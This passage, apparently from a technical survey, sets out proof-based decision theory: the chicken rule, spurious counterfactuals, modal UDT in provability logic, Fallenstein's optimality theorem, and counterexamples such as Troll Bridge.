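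This determines what an agent has to do to be optimal in every simple universe, meaning one that just assigns a utility to each action. Suppose utilities have no upper limit and, in some simple universe, the calculation stops before the agent has tried every action. If we raise the utility of an untried action above all the others, the calculation stays the same because it never used that utility. The agent still doesn't take that action, so it is not optimal in the new universe.

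An optimal agent must instead take each action once while S refutes it, and then choose the one with the highest utility. An agent with the chicken rule behaves this way. The order of the actions can vary slightly more than in Slepnev's algorithm, because the first refuted action the agent takes is always the same, but the second can depend on the utility of the first, and so on.

The result does not quite cover all agents. An agent that fails to halt on some profiles might still be optimal if those profiles never arise, a possibility Benson-Tilsen left open. The result also concerns only agents that have to do well in every simple universe. A program that always takes the 10 does perfectly well in the five-and-ten problem without the chicken rule.

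An agent can behave this way without a separate chicken step in its code. In a comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), a reader wrote that agents with a halting oracle or written in modal logic don't need the rule. Nesov made the same point about the provability-logic version in a comment on *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* (2023), which independently rediscovered the rule for agents with bounded proof searches. Both comments are consistent with the theorem, because an agent that looks for the best outcome first has the rule built in, as in Slepnev's ordered list of conditions for Newcomb's problem.

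### Criticism of the rule

Benson-Tilsen was not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He took his results as slight evidence that this may be unavoidable for agents that know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. He hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty, which would describe how to reason without knowing all those consequences, might avoid the problem.

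*Initial thoughts on dissolving couldness* argues that an agent can regard its options as open because no algorithm can predict every program. A commenter replied that a particular program may still be easy to predict. In the commenter's view, an agent that can predict itself is limited in what it can usefully think about, and the purpose of the chicken rule is to prevent such self-knowledge.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack. Its example is an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. Brain scans might let one prove that the agent pictures 5 without first proving that it takes the 5. Taking the 10 would mean picturing 10, so assuming that the agent takes the 10 leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff can be proved. A predictor's forecast could cause the same problem. The post argues that the rule doesn't help because the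 proof is about something correlated with the action, not the action itself.

This doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. If S proves that the agent pictures 5, and that taking the 10 would mean picturing 10, then S also proves A()≠10. The oracle reports that refutation however S proved it, and the agent takes the 10. A sound S therefore can't prove that the agent pictures 5. The bounded rule gives similar protection, because a proof of a false payoff that uses this contradiction already contains most of a refutation of the action. The post's other complaint, that the rule excludes only one kind of contradiction and doesn't define how to construct counterfactuals, is harder to dismiss.

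The rule is also difficult to carry over to agents that use probabilities, which can't evaluate an action of probability zero. The natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warned that in a framework developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues for agents that reason about their own probabilities, this might give the action only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive real number. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) describes a related difficulty with ordinary small probabilities. Calculating what follows from an event involves dividing by its probability, so errors grow as the event becomes less likely.

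*Two Major Obstacles* discusses another counterpart to the chicken rule, for agents that use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε. The chicken rule never triggers if S is sound, but this agent sometimes takes bad actions, and one of them could be disastrous.

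Random actions can also give the agent misleading evidence. Suppose the agent gets a small reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and can't foresee when the agent will act at random. A random action therefore doesn't change the prediction, and taking the 10 gives more reward in those cases. The agent learns to take the 10 and loses the larger reward.

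### Would an agent keep the rule?

Benson-Tilsen also wondered whether an agent that could edit its own source code would delete the rule. It might have a reason to. The rule never triggers if S is sound, but S can't prove that it will never trigger, so S can't rule out that the rule will one day make the agent do something terrible.

*Musings on Exploration* treats the chicken rule as an implicit form of exploration and predicts that agents would remove exploration steps as they matured. Some actions, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, are irreversible, and an agent shouldn't try them just to learn what happens. The post compares AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward over all computable environments, with a version that also explores. AIXI does better than the exploring version when both are judged by AIXI's own probabilities.

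A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent would keep exploring if exploration was useful and the agent could recognise this. The commenter thought the case for the chicken rule was clearer, because the rule never has to be used and it was hard to see how the agent could make decisions without it. The agent might realise that deleting the rule would leave it unable to reason about the actions it doesn't take.

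The commenter compared the choice to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see inside both boxes before it chooses. If the second box is full, taking both pays 1,000 more. But the predictor fills the box only for agents that would leave the 1,000 behind, so an agent that would take both never sees a full box. Similarly, an agent that has just seen a proof that it won't take a terrible action would do better to ignore the chicken rule. But because it would follow the rule even then, no such proof exists, and it can reason about its options in the ordinary case.

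The commenter thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could start with the chicken rule and use it to decide when not to apply the rule, but was less sure that the same would hold for exploration. Arguments about which parts of itself an agent would keep rely heavily on Löb's theorem, which fails if "provable" is replaced by "at least 95% likely".

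## Replacing the oracle with provability logic, 2014 to 2015

An agent with a provability oracle makes a short list of queries, each checking whether S proves that a given action leads to a given outcome. When S is PA, the provability logic GL can express these queries directly, and an ordinary computer can answer them. Slepnev reformulated the oracle agents in this logic in 2014, in a post that the Alignment Forum now lists as cousin_it (2017), *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. Fallenstein then wrote a tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, on turning an oracle program into a formula.

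### From a program to a formula

GL doesn't need □φ → □□φ as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it follows from Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, with φ ∧ □φ substituted for φ. If φ is provable, so is □(φ ∧ □φ) → (φ ∧ □φ), since □(φ ∧ □φ) implies □φ. The axiom then gives □(φ ∧ □φ), and therefore □□φ.

Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for arithmetic, meaning that GL proves every general principle about provability that PA can prove. If PA proves every sentence of a certain form, whatever arithmetical sentences replace the letters, then GL proves the corresponding formula.

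Fallenstein's tutorial starts with this pair of programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:  return 10
    else:        return 5

A():
    if S proves "A()=1 → U()=10":  return 1
    if S proves "A()=2 → U()=10":  return 2
    return 2
```

Let A stand for "A()=1" and U for "U()=10". The last two lines of the agent both return 2, so the agent takes action 1 exactly when the first proof exists. PA therefore proves A ↔ □(A → U) from the agent's code, and it proves U ↔ A from the code of the universe. Substituting A for U gives A ↔ □(A → A). Since A → A is a tautology, PA proves □(A → A), and hence A. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

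PA therefore proves what this agent does, even though the agent consults an oracle about PA. Slepnev's 2011 agent used the chicken rule to prevent such a proof.

If the same agent cannot get the good outcome, U is false whatever it does, and the definition becomes A ↔ □¬A. The solution is A ↔ □⊥, so the agent takes action 1 only in models where PA is inconsistent. In the level table, A is true at level 0 and false at every other level.

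### The fixed-point theorem

A self-referential definition can be impossible to satisfy, like p ↔ ¬p, or satisfied by every sentence, like p ↔ p. The fixed-point theorem rules out both problems for any definition p ↔ F(p) in which every p on the right is inside a box, and most of its proofs also give a method for computing the solution.

An agent with several actions needs several formulas that refer to one another. A comment on *A primer on provability logic* proves the theorem for this case by solving for one letter at a time and substituting each solution into the remaining formulas.

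Fallenstein used the theorem to define decision theories and decision problems. A decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, stating when the agent takes that action. These formulas can refer to actions and outcomes only inside boxes. A decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, which may also refer to the agent's action outside boxes, because a universe can run the agent it contains. An agent that ran its own universe would start an infinite regress, so it has to reason about the universe through proofs.

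Substituting the problem's formulas into the decision theory's formulas keeps every reference to the agent's action inside a box. The theorem therefore applies, so every decision theory has exactly one well-defined action in every decision problem.

An oracle has to answer every question about what PA proves, but the agent asks only a finite number of questions, and GL can express all of them. A program can decide whether GL proves a formula by searching through finite trees of limited depth. This search needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. It may still take very long, although the formulas for most agents in this literature are short. Deciding GL is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable with polynomial memory.

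*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes a Haskell program that calculates how two such agents play against each other. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended it to agents that face a decision problem.

### Modal UDT

The agent they added is modal UDT. It has a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes, ranked by preference:

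```
A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in order:
            if S proves "A()=a → U()=u":  return a
    return the default action
```

Slepnev's version gives the same result. It first collects all the provable implications, then picks the action with the best outcome, breaking ties by the order of the actions.

With two actions, a and ¬a, and two outcomes, o (good) and ¬o (bad), the whole agent fits into one formula. It takes action a exactly when

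□(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)).

In words, the agent takes a if a provably leads to the good outcome, or if a provably leads to the bad outcome and ¬a does not provably lead to the good one. For larger agents, Fallenstein lists every possible pattern of answers to the agent's questions, runs the code on each, and joins the patterns that lead to a given action. Two actions and three outcomes give six questions and 64 patterns.

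The method can also choose a policy. Slepnev applies it to the absent-minded driver, who must go straight at the first intersection and turn at the second to get home, but can't tell them apart. The driver flips a coin at each intersection. One sentence of arithmetic describes what he does on heads and another what he does on tails, so there are four policies. The agent ranks them by how many of the four possible pairs of flips get him home. If he ignores the coin, he never gets home. If he goes straight on heads and turns on tails, he gets home when the flips are heads then tails. No policy does better, so the agent chooses this one, which gives him a one-in-four chance of getting home.

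Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule. When Slepnev presented his version, he remarked that he could no longer remember why the rule had been necessary. Fallenstein pointed out that the 2011 agent looks for only one utility per action, so if S proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent may find a falsely low utility for it. Modal UDT first checks whether an action leads to the best outcome, and S proves this for any action it refutes. Abram Demski called this an implicit chicken rule.

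But the implicit rule is weaker than the explicit one. Suppose S is sound and refutes action a. The agent must then stop at a or an earlier action in the list while it is still asking about the best outcome. It can't stop at a, because then S would have proved a falsehood. So it stops at an earlier action, which S proves to have the best outcome, and gets that outcome. The agent therefore either gets the best outcome on its list or has a consistent theory for each of its actions. Slepnev originally claimed in his post that spurious implications were unprovable, but he accepted this correction from Fallenstein.

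### The five-and-ten problem in both orders

The five-and-ten problem shows both possibilities. The agent prefers the outcome 10 to the outcome 5, and it can list its two actions in either order.

| Level | Action if taking the 5 comes first | Proof it acts on | Action if taking the 10 comes first | Proof it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the 5 | A()=5 → U()=10 | Takes the 10 | A()=10 → U()=10 |
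| 1 | Takes the 10 | A()=10 → U()=10 | Takes the 10 | A()=10 → U()=10 |
| 2 and above | Takes the 10 | A()=10 → U()=10 | Takes the 10 | A()=10 → U()=10 |

If taking the 5 comes first, the agent takes it at level 0, where everything is provable, and gets only 5. From level 1 on, it is no longer provable that taking the 5 yields 10, so the agent takes the 10. Each action occurs at some level, so S refutes neither. The theory S + A()=5 is consistent and gives the correct payoff of 5.

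If taking the 10 comes first, the agent takes it at every level. S then proves A()=10 and refutes A()=5, so S + A()=5 is inconsistent. S also proves the spurious implication A()=5 → U()=10, but the agent still gets 10.

The spurious implication that misled earlier agents made the 10 look worthless. Here it makes the 5 look as good as the 10, but no better, because 10 is the best outcome on the list. One commenter concluded that an agent doesn't need to get rid of all spurious counterfactuals, "only the malignant ones". So an agent can choose well without a consistent theory of what would happen if it acted differently, unless it has to compare the alternatives.

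Whether the theory exists can depend on a detail that doesn't affect the payoffs. Suppose the list of outcomes also includes 20, which this universe never returns, and taking the 10 still comes first. The 20 then plays the same role as the infinite utility in Benson-Tilsen's agents. The agent takes each action once at the two lowest levels, so both counterfactual theories are consistent, and it still takes the 10 in reality.

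### "Evil" decision problems

Slepnev expected his approach to succeed on "fair" problems, in which every action provably leads to some outcome. Fallenstein defines a fair problem as one whose outcome depends only on the action, which matches Benson-Tilsen's other assumption. Fallenstein calls such a problem extensional, and provably extensional if GL proves that it is. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code qualifies, because the agent's action appears in the universe's definition only outside boxes.

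No decision theory does as well as possible on all of these problems. An informal argument for this had appeared on LessWrong, and Fallenstein turned it into a proof in GL. For any decision theory T, one can build a universe that computes what T would do in that same universe, then gives the second-best outcome to a player who does the same and the best outcome to a player who does anything else. T therefore always gets the second-best outcome, although a program that simply returns another action gets the best. The problem is "evil" towards T, but it is provably extensional, because what T would do is a fixed fact about the universe and the outcome otherwise depends only on the player's action.

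Here is what happens when modal UDT, with proofs in PA and two actions, faces the evil problem built for it:

| Level | Action | Proof it acts on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Action 1 leads to the best outcome | Second-best |
| 1 | 2 | Action 2 leads to the best outcome | Second-best |
| 2 and above | 1 | Action 1 leads to the second-best outcome | Second-best |

In reality the agent takes action 1, so a program that always returns 2 would get the best outcome. PA can't prove this, because at level 1 modal UDT also takes action 2, and the program would get only the second-best outcome there. PA+2 excludes levels 0 and 1, so it proves that modal UDT with PA takes action 1 and that a different player would do better with action 2. A version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome, but there is another evil problem for that version.

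### The optimality theorem

Provability in a stronger theory can be expressed with the same operator, since □(φ → ψ) means that PA with the extra axiom φ proves ψ. LaVictoire and colleagues had already combined theories this way in PrudentBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot defects against that program because it finds no proof in PA that the program cooperates. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but PA can't, because it can't prove that any statement is unprovable in PA.

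Fallenstein's theorem says that for every provably extensional problem, there is a number n such that modal UDT with PA+n gets the best outcome that any agent can get. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let f(i) be the outcome for a program that always takes action i. By extensionality, every agent that takes action i gets f(i).
2. The statement that this program gets f(i) has no variables, so from some level on it is true in every row of the level table. If n is large enough to exclude the earlier levels, PA+n proves it for every action.
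3. PA+n then proves A()=i → U()=f(i) for modal UDT as well, because GL proves that the problem is extensional.
4. Let j be the best of the outcomes f(i). The search finds a proof for j at the latest when it reaches an action with f(i) = j.
5. If the search stops earlier, it has found a proof that its action leads to an outcome at least as good as j. PA+n is sound, so the agent gets that outcome, and no agent can get anything better than j.

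In the original version, Fallenstein added the true outcome of every action to PA as an axiom, which seems to give the agent the answer. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that the consistency axioms are enough, so the designer only needs to know how far up the tower to go, and nothing else about the payoffs.

No single n works for every problem, because modal UDT with PA+n has its own evil problem for each n. A reader proposed a more direct comparison, which Fallenstein also proved. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory if the formal theory it uses is sound and proves which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets.

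The theorem doesn't cover universes that try to prove what the agent will do. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the second box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. Two agents that both one-box can then get different payoffs, because PA may be able to prove it for only one of them. Modal UDT with PA does badly here. If it lists one-boxing first, the table looks like this:

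| Level | Action | Second box | U() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-boxes | Full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Two-boxes | Full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | Two-boxes | Empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | One-boxes | Empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | Default action | Empty | 0 or 1,000 |

By level 4 each action has led to two different payoffs, so no implication is provable and the agent returns its default action. A program that always one-boxes would get 1,000,000. Fallenstein and Soares first worked out a different answer by hand, but their Haskell program returned the default action, and when they rechecked the proof they found a mistake.

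No agent in the framework can do well in every universe of this kind. Suppose one universe gives a good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action a, and another does so exactly when PA proves that the agent doesn't. At level 0 every box is true, so a decision theory's formulas give the same action in both universes. Whichever action this is, the good outcome in one of the universes requires proving a statement that is false at level 0, which PA can't do. But for either universe alone, a program that always takes the right action gets the good outcome.

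### Replacing the agent or supposing that it acts differently

Calling an action suboptimal involves a counterfactual too, but one considered from outside the agent. *Third-person counterfactuals*, also by Fallenstein, distinguishes this third-person question, whether some agent should have acted differently, from the first-person question an agent asks while deciding.

The optimality theorem addresses the third-person question by comparing the agent with other programs put in its place. Fallenstein calls this replacement a physical counterfactual. In a logical counterfactual, we keep the agent and suppose that this same program had returned something else. Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein considered both during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI and chose replacement because it looked easier to reason about. They soon had a first version of the theorem, for agents with limited proof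 lengths.

The two kinds disagree about evil problems. A different program in T's place can get the best outcome. But if T itself had acted differently, the universe's calculation of what T does would also have come out differently, and T would still have gotten the second-best outcome. From this point of view, T made no mistake. The level table is consistent with this, since modal UDT gets the second-best outcome at every level, whichever action it takes there.

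Fallenstein's definition of the logical version uses the same implications as the agent. Action i leads to outcome j if S proves A()=i → U()=j and does not refute A()=i. This leaves three possibilities for each action:

- There is exactly one such outcome, and the definition returns it.
- S refutes the action. There are "not enough counterfactuals", because no model of S contains the action.
- S doesn't refute the action but proves no outcome for it. The counterfactuals are "ambiguous", because the action has different outcomes in different models.

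If S refutes the action or the counterfactuals are ambiguous, the definition gives no answer. For Soares and Fallenstein's program that always returns Low, it therefore doesn't specify what Med would have led to, so it doesn't wrongly favor Med.

In one ambiguous case, action 1 has a good outcome exactly when PA is consistent, and action 2 has a good outcome exactly when PA is inconsistent. If modal UDT with PA lists action 1 first, it takes that action at level 0, where the outcome is bad, and again at level 2, where it is good. PA therefore can't prove either outcome for action 1. PA does prove that action 2 leads to the bad outcome, because the agent doesn't take action 2 at level 0. From level 3 on, the agent has no proof of a better outcome, so it takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome. One commenter suggested allowing true extra axioms in the definition. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent,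 so modal UDT with PA+1 proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome and takes it.

Fallenstein calls an agent and a universe "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome in the sense of the definition. Modal UDT is then optimal among its options, because it stops at the best outcome that any action leads to. It can't stop earlier, since each action has only one provable outcome, and it can't miss the best one, since the proof exists.

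The five-and-ten problem with the 10 listed first is not fully informative, since S proves that the agent doesn't take the 5. To include such cases, Fallenstein also counts a problem as "sufficiently informative" if there is a particular action that S proves leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent then stops at that action or an earlier one that S proves leads to the same outcome, and since S is sound, the agent gets the best outcome.

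Fallenstein described this optimality result as rather trivial. It compares modal UDT's choice with the same implications the agent used to make it, so it can't reveal a mistake in those implications. Fallenstein had in mind a fully informative problem in which modal UDT passes all of these tests and still takes what looks like the wrong action.

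## Objections to the counterfactual worlds, 2013 to 2019

The chicken rule gives an agent with a provability oracle a consistent theory of what follows from each action, but some of these theories describe strange worlds. If S is sound and proves a utility for every action, the agent can take an action other than its real choice only in a model where S "proves" that it doesn't take that action. In Newcomb's problem, these worlds still give the right payoffs. Between 2013 and 2019, several people described universes in which such worlds mislead the agent.

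### Two players who inspect their actions in different orders

In March 2013, a LessWrong member writing as Karl pointed out that Slepnev's 2011 algorithm doesn't specify the order in which the agent asks whether S refutes its actions. Karl had at first thought it obvious that the order made no difference. But it matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two players who use the same order cooperate. Suppose instead that one asks about defecting first and the other asks about cooperating first, and that they are otherwise identical:

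| Level | Player who inspects defecting first | Player who inspects cooperating first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defects, gets 5 | Cooperates, gets 0 | Chicken rule |
| 1 | Cooperates, gets 0 | Defects, gets 5 | Chicken rule |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | Provable utilities are 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating |
| 3 and above | Gives up | Gives up | Defecting has no provable utility |

The payoff for mutual defection is less than 5, so by level 3 each player has received two different payoffs for defecting, and S can't prove either of them.

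Karl needed only level 0 to see that the players can't cooperate. PA proves nothing that is false in any of its models. In a model where PA is inconsistent, the second player cooperates and gets 0, so the player can never prove that it would get anything else by cooperating. Karl argued that this problem is general, because however one designs the agent, some model of PA makes everything provable, and the agent's behavior depends on what happens in that model.

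One commenter suggested replacing the chicken rule with a stronger oracle. The agent would look through all theorems of the form A()=a → U()≥u, return the action with the highest u, and report an error if no u was highest. Karl used Löb's theorem to argue that this agent would report an error. If PA proves that the agent reports an error, it also proves that the agent takes no action. Every lower bound is then provable for every action, so no u is highest and the agent does report an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent reports an error.

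The commenter then suggested that the agent go through the theorems of PA in order and take whichever action it first finds refuted. Karl thought this could work if PA proved that both players' orderings of the theorems lead to the same action. Otherwise the players would act differently in some model of PA, and the original problem would return.

Slepnev replied that he had claimed cooperation only for identical agents. He asked whether an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself that has an innocent-looking change, when it can't prove that the copy will cooperate. He considered UDT essentially a theory for a single player that looks for exact logical copies of itself in the world, and suspected that games between different players needed a big new insight.

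### A universe that penalizes playing chicken

Karl's players give up because they can't prove what defecting leads to. In 2015 Fallenstein described a universe in which an agent can prove exactly one outcome for each action and still takes what looks like the wrong one:

```
U():
    if A() = 2:              return the middle outcome
    if S proves "A() ≠ 1":   return the worst outcome
    else:                    return the best outcome
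```

A sound S never refutes an action that the agent takes, so any agent that actually takes action 1, such as a program that always does, gets the best outcome. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome being considered, but in this problem that is action 2.

The proof uses Löb's theorem. Let X be the sentence "if A()=1, then U() returns the worst outcome".

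1. Suppose that S proves X and that the agent takes action 1.
2. From the code of U(), S proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the search ends there at the latest. Since the agent returned action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best or the middle outcome.
3. By X, action 1 also provably leads to the worst outcome. U() returns only one outcome, so S proves A()≠1.
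4. U() therefore returns the worst outcome.
5. S can carry out steps 1 to 4, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, it proves X.

If the agent really took action 1, it would get the worst outcome, which requires S to prove A()≠1. A sound S can't prove this, so the agent takes action 2. The level table agrees:

| Level | Action | Proof it acts on | Does S prove A()≠1? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
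| 0 | 1 | Action 1 leads to the best outcome | Yes | Worst |
| 1 | 2 | Action 2 leads to the best outcome | No | Middle |
| 2 and above | 2 | Action 2 leads to the middle outcome | No | Middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where S proves everything, including that the agent won't take action 1. The theory S + A()=1 is consistent, but it describes only worlds in which action 1 has the worst outcome.

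Fallenstein's remarks about stronger theories are not quite consistent. In one passage, Fallenstein claims that modal UDT also takes action 2 if it searches for proofs in a theory stronger than PA. In another, Fallenstein says that the proof works only for PA and that each stronger theory needs its own version of the problem. If the problem is left unchanged, whether modal UDT takes action 2 in a stronger theory depends on the order of the actions, as the level table shows.

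Suppose the agent uses PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, while U() still checks what PA proves. PA+1 excludes level 0, so everything is provable in PA+1 at both level 0 and level 1.

- If action 1 comes first, as in Fallenstein's version, the agent takes it at both levels. At level 1, PA no longer refutes action 1, so the agent gets the best outcome. From then on it has a correct proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome, and it keeps taking action 1.
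- If action 2 comes first, the agent takes it at both levels. It tries action 1 only at level 2, where PA "proves" that it won't, and gets the worst outcome. From level 3 on, it takes action 2.

With action 2 first, going further up the tower of theories only delays the bad experience with action 1.

Fallenstein's optimality theorem doesn't cover this problem because the theorem requires the outcome to depend provably on the action alone. Fallenstein suspected that the problem fails this requirement but hadn't tried to prove it. Two programs that both take action 1 at level 1 show that it does fail. The first always takes action 1 and gets the best outcome at that level. The second takes action 1 exactly when PA is consistent. It took action 2 at level 0, so at level 1 PA refutes action 1 and the program gets the worst outcome.

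Every agent fails on the "evil" problem built for it, so failing on one problem is not unusual. Fallenstein was more concerned about what the definition in *Third-person counterfactuals* implies about modal UDT's failure. On an evil problem, the definition sensibly implies that the agent would have done no better by acting differently. When the counterfactuals are ambiguous, it gives no answer, so we at least know not to expect a good choice. Here we get no such warning, because each action has exactly one provable outcome and S refutes neither action, so the definition counts modal UDT's choice as optimal.

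### Shorter proofs as a test of counterfactuals

Provability alone may be too crude a test, and perhaps one should also compare the lengths of the proofs. Scott Garrabrant proposed a conjecture of this kind, nicknamed the "trolljecture", which came out of a MIRI workshop. Under this conjecture, if S has a proof of φ → ψ that is much shorter than any proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ should be a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. For an ordinary program, both implications are provable when φ is false, but the natural proof would be short, while the spurious one would have to follow the program's whole run.

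The conjecture was deliberately informal. People seem to recognise a "legitimate counterfactual consequence", but the term has no formal definition, and finding one would solve many open problems in decision theory. "Much shorter" and "the length of the shortest proof" also lack exact definitions.

Sam Eisenstat, another contributor to this research, found a universe in which the short proof gives the wrong answer. He presents it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

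```
U():
    if A() = 2:                    return 5
    if PA proves a contradiction:  return 0
    return 10

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10":  return 1
    else:                           return 2
```

The agent is a simplified modal UDT. Action 2 clearly leads to 5, so the agent only has to find out whether action 1 leads to 10. PA can prove that it leads to 0:

1. If A()=1, the agent found a proof of A()=1 → U()=10.
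2. PA can then prove that this proof exists, and hence that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, and U() returns 0.

If PA is sound, it has no proof of A()=1 → U()=10, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA also has no proof of A()=1 → U()≠0, because the agent takes action 1 and gets 0 in a model where PA is inconsistent. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have gotten 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

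Eisenstat finds both conclusions implausible because one would expect the agent to get 10 and PA to remain consistent. Even someone unsure how to judge such a strange case might give some probability to each payoff, and it would be surprising if the right definition of a counterfactual made the less intuitive payoff certain.

He locates the mistake in step 1, the inference from the agent's action to the success of its proof search. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from an effect back to its cause. It is logically valid, but it isn't what we normally mean by supposing that someone acts differently. Causal models represent such a supposition by cutting the links between the action and its causes, so that the change affects only the action's effects. Eisenstat's example shows that logic has no good counterpart of this operation yet.

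The same problem arises if the agent has no oracle and instead checks only proofs of up to n symbols. The argument that action 1 leads to 0 still works, and the length of its proof grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove A()=1 → U()=10 by running the agent and showing that it doesn't take action 1. But this proof must be longer than n symbols, because the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. Any proof of the plausible payoff is therefore much longer than the shortest proof of the implausible one.

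*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the conjecture by using proof lengths to measure the distance from a set of axioms to a statement. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too, as stated in a note added to the post.

The idea continued to attract people anyway. *an approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the demski prior* describes a random process that samples sentences and accepts them one at a time. If φ → ψ has a simple proof, the process will probably have accepted the axioms the proof needs before it reaches ψ, so ψ will probably be true given φ. The post describes this as in the spirit of the conjecture. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a variant of logical induction so that questions about impossible worlds have definite answers. This required replacing probabilities with a more general kind of measure. Neither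 approach explains why a short proof that reasons from an action to its cause should count.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents Eisenstat's results through a story that Demski tentatively credits to someone else. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely and better than an explosion:

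```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent:  return −10
        else:                   return 10
    else:  return 0
```

Demski considers an agent that takes the action with the highest provable utility. Let X be the sentence A()=cross → U()=−10.

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
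3. This proof and X together refute crossing, so PA proves A()≠cross.
4. PA then also proves A()=cross → U()=10, because the premise is false. The agent crosses when it finds such a proof, so PA proves that the agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, so X is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

Demski's version skips step 4. A commenter asked how a proof that the agent doesn't cross makes PA inconsistent, then worked out the missing argument. The agent doesn't cross because crossing provably leads to −10 and wading to 0.

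Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed. He thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen, but it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't know that its logic is consistent.

### The order of inspection on the bridge

Step 4 requires the agent to check crossing before wading when it looks for a proof of the best outcome. Demski doesn't calculate what Slepnev's 2011 agent, with its explicit chicken rule, would do in either order. The following calculation is therefore neither his nor Eisenstat's:

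| Level | If the agent inspects crossing first | If it inspects crossing second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crosses because of the chicken rule, gets −10 | Wades because of the chicken rule, gets 0 |
| 1 | Wades because of the chicken rule, gets 0 | Crosses because of the chicken rule, gets 10 |
| 2 and above | Wades, since the provable utilities are −10 for crossing and 0 for wading | Crosses, since the provable utilities are 10 for crossing and 0 for wading |

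PA is inconsistent only at level 0. An agent that inspects crossing first tries the bridge at level 0 and gets blown up, while one that inspects it second doesn't try the bridge until level 1, where crossing is safe.

So an agent that acts only on proofs can cross the bridge after all, without proving that PA is consistent. It only needs to prove that if it crosses, PA is consistent. This is easy because the agent would wade if PA were inconsistent. This argument also reasons from the action to its cause, but here it happens to lead to the better choice.

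A slightly different troll removes the difference. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge if □□⊥ is true, that is, if PA proves its own inconsistency. This is false in reality, but it is true at both level 0 and level 1:

| Level | If the agent inspects crossing first | If it inspects crossing second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crosses, gets −10 | Wades, gets 0 |
| 1 | Wades, gets 0 | Crosses, gets −10 |
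| 2 and above | Wades | Wades |

The same troll works for both orders if it checks whether S refutes crossing. That condition is equivalent to □⊥ if the agent inspects crossing first, and to □□⊥ if it inspects crossing second. The agent refuses to cross in either case. This is Fallenstein's universe with outcomes 10, 0 and −10.

A commenter noticed that the argument depends on what the agent does when its search fails. Demski gave a similar answer, that one can adapt the troll to the agent so that crossing still counts as a sign of bad reasoning. He also found it worrying in itself that an agent's good sense could depend on such a detail.

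### An agent that can weigh risks

In another version, the agent assigns probabilities to statements, with probability 0 for anything PA refutes and 1 for anything it proves. If crossing has probability 0, the agent crosses, and if not crossing has probability 0, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if the expected utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

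Suppose that PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and that the agent crosses. The expected utility of crossing is then below 0, so the agent can't have crossed to maximize expected utility. It must have crossed because crossing had probability 0, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent is certain of it.

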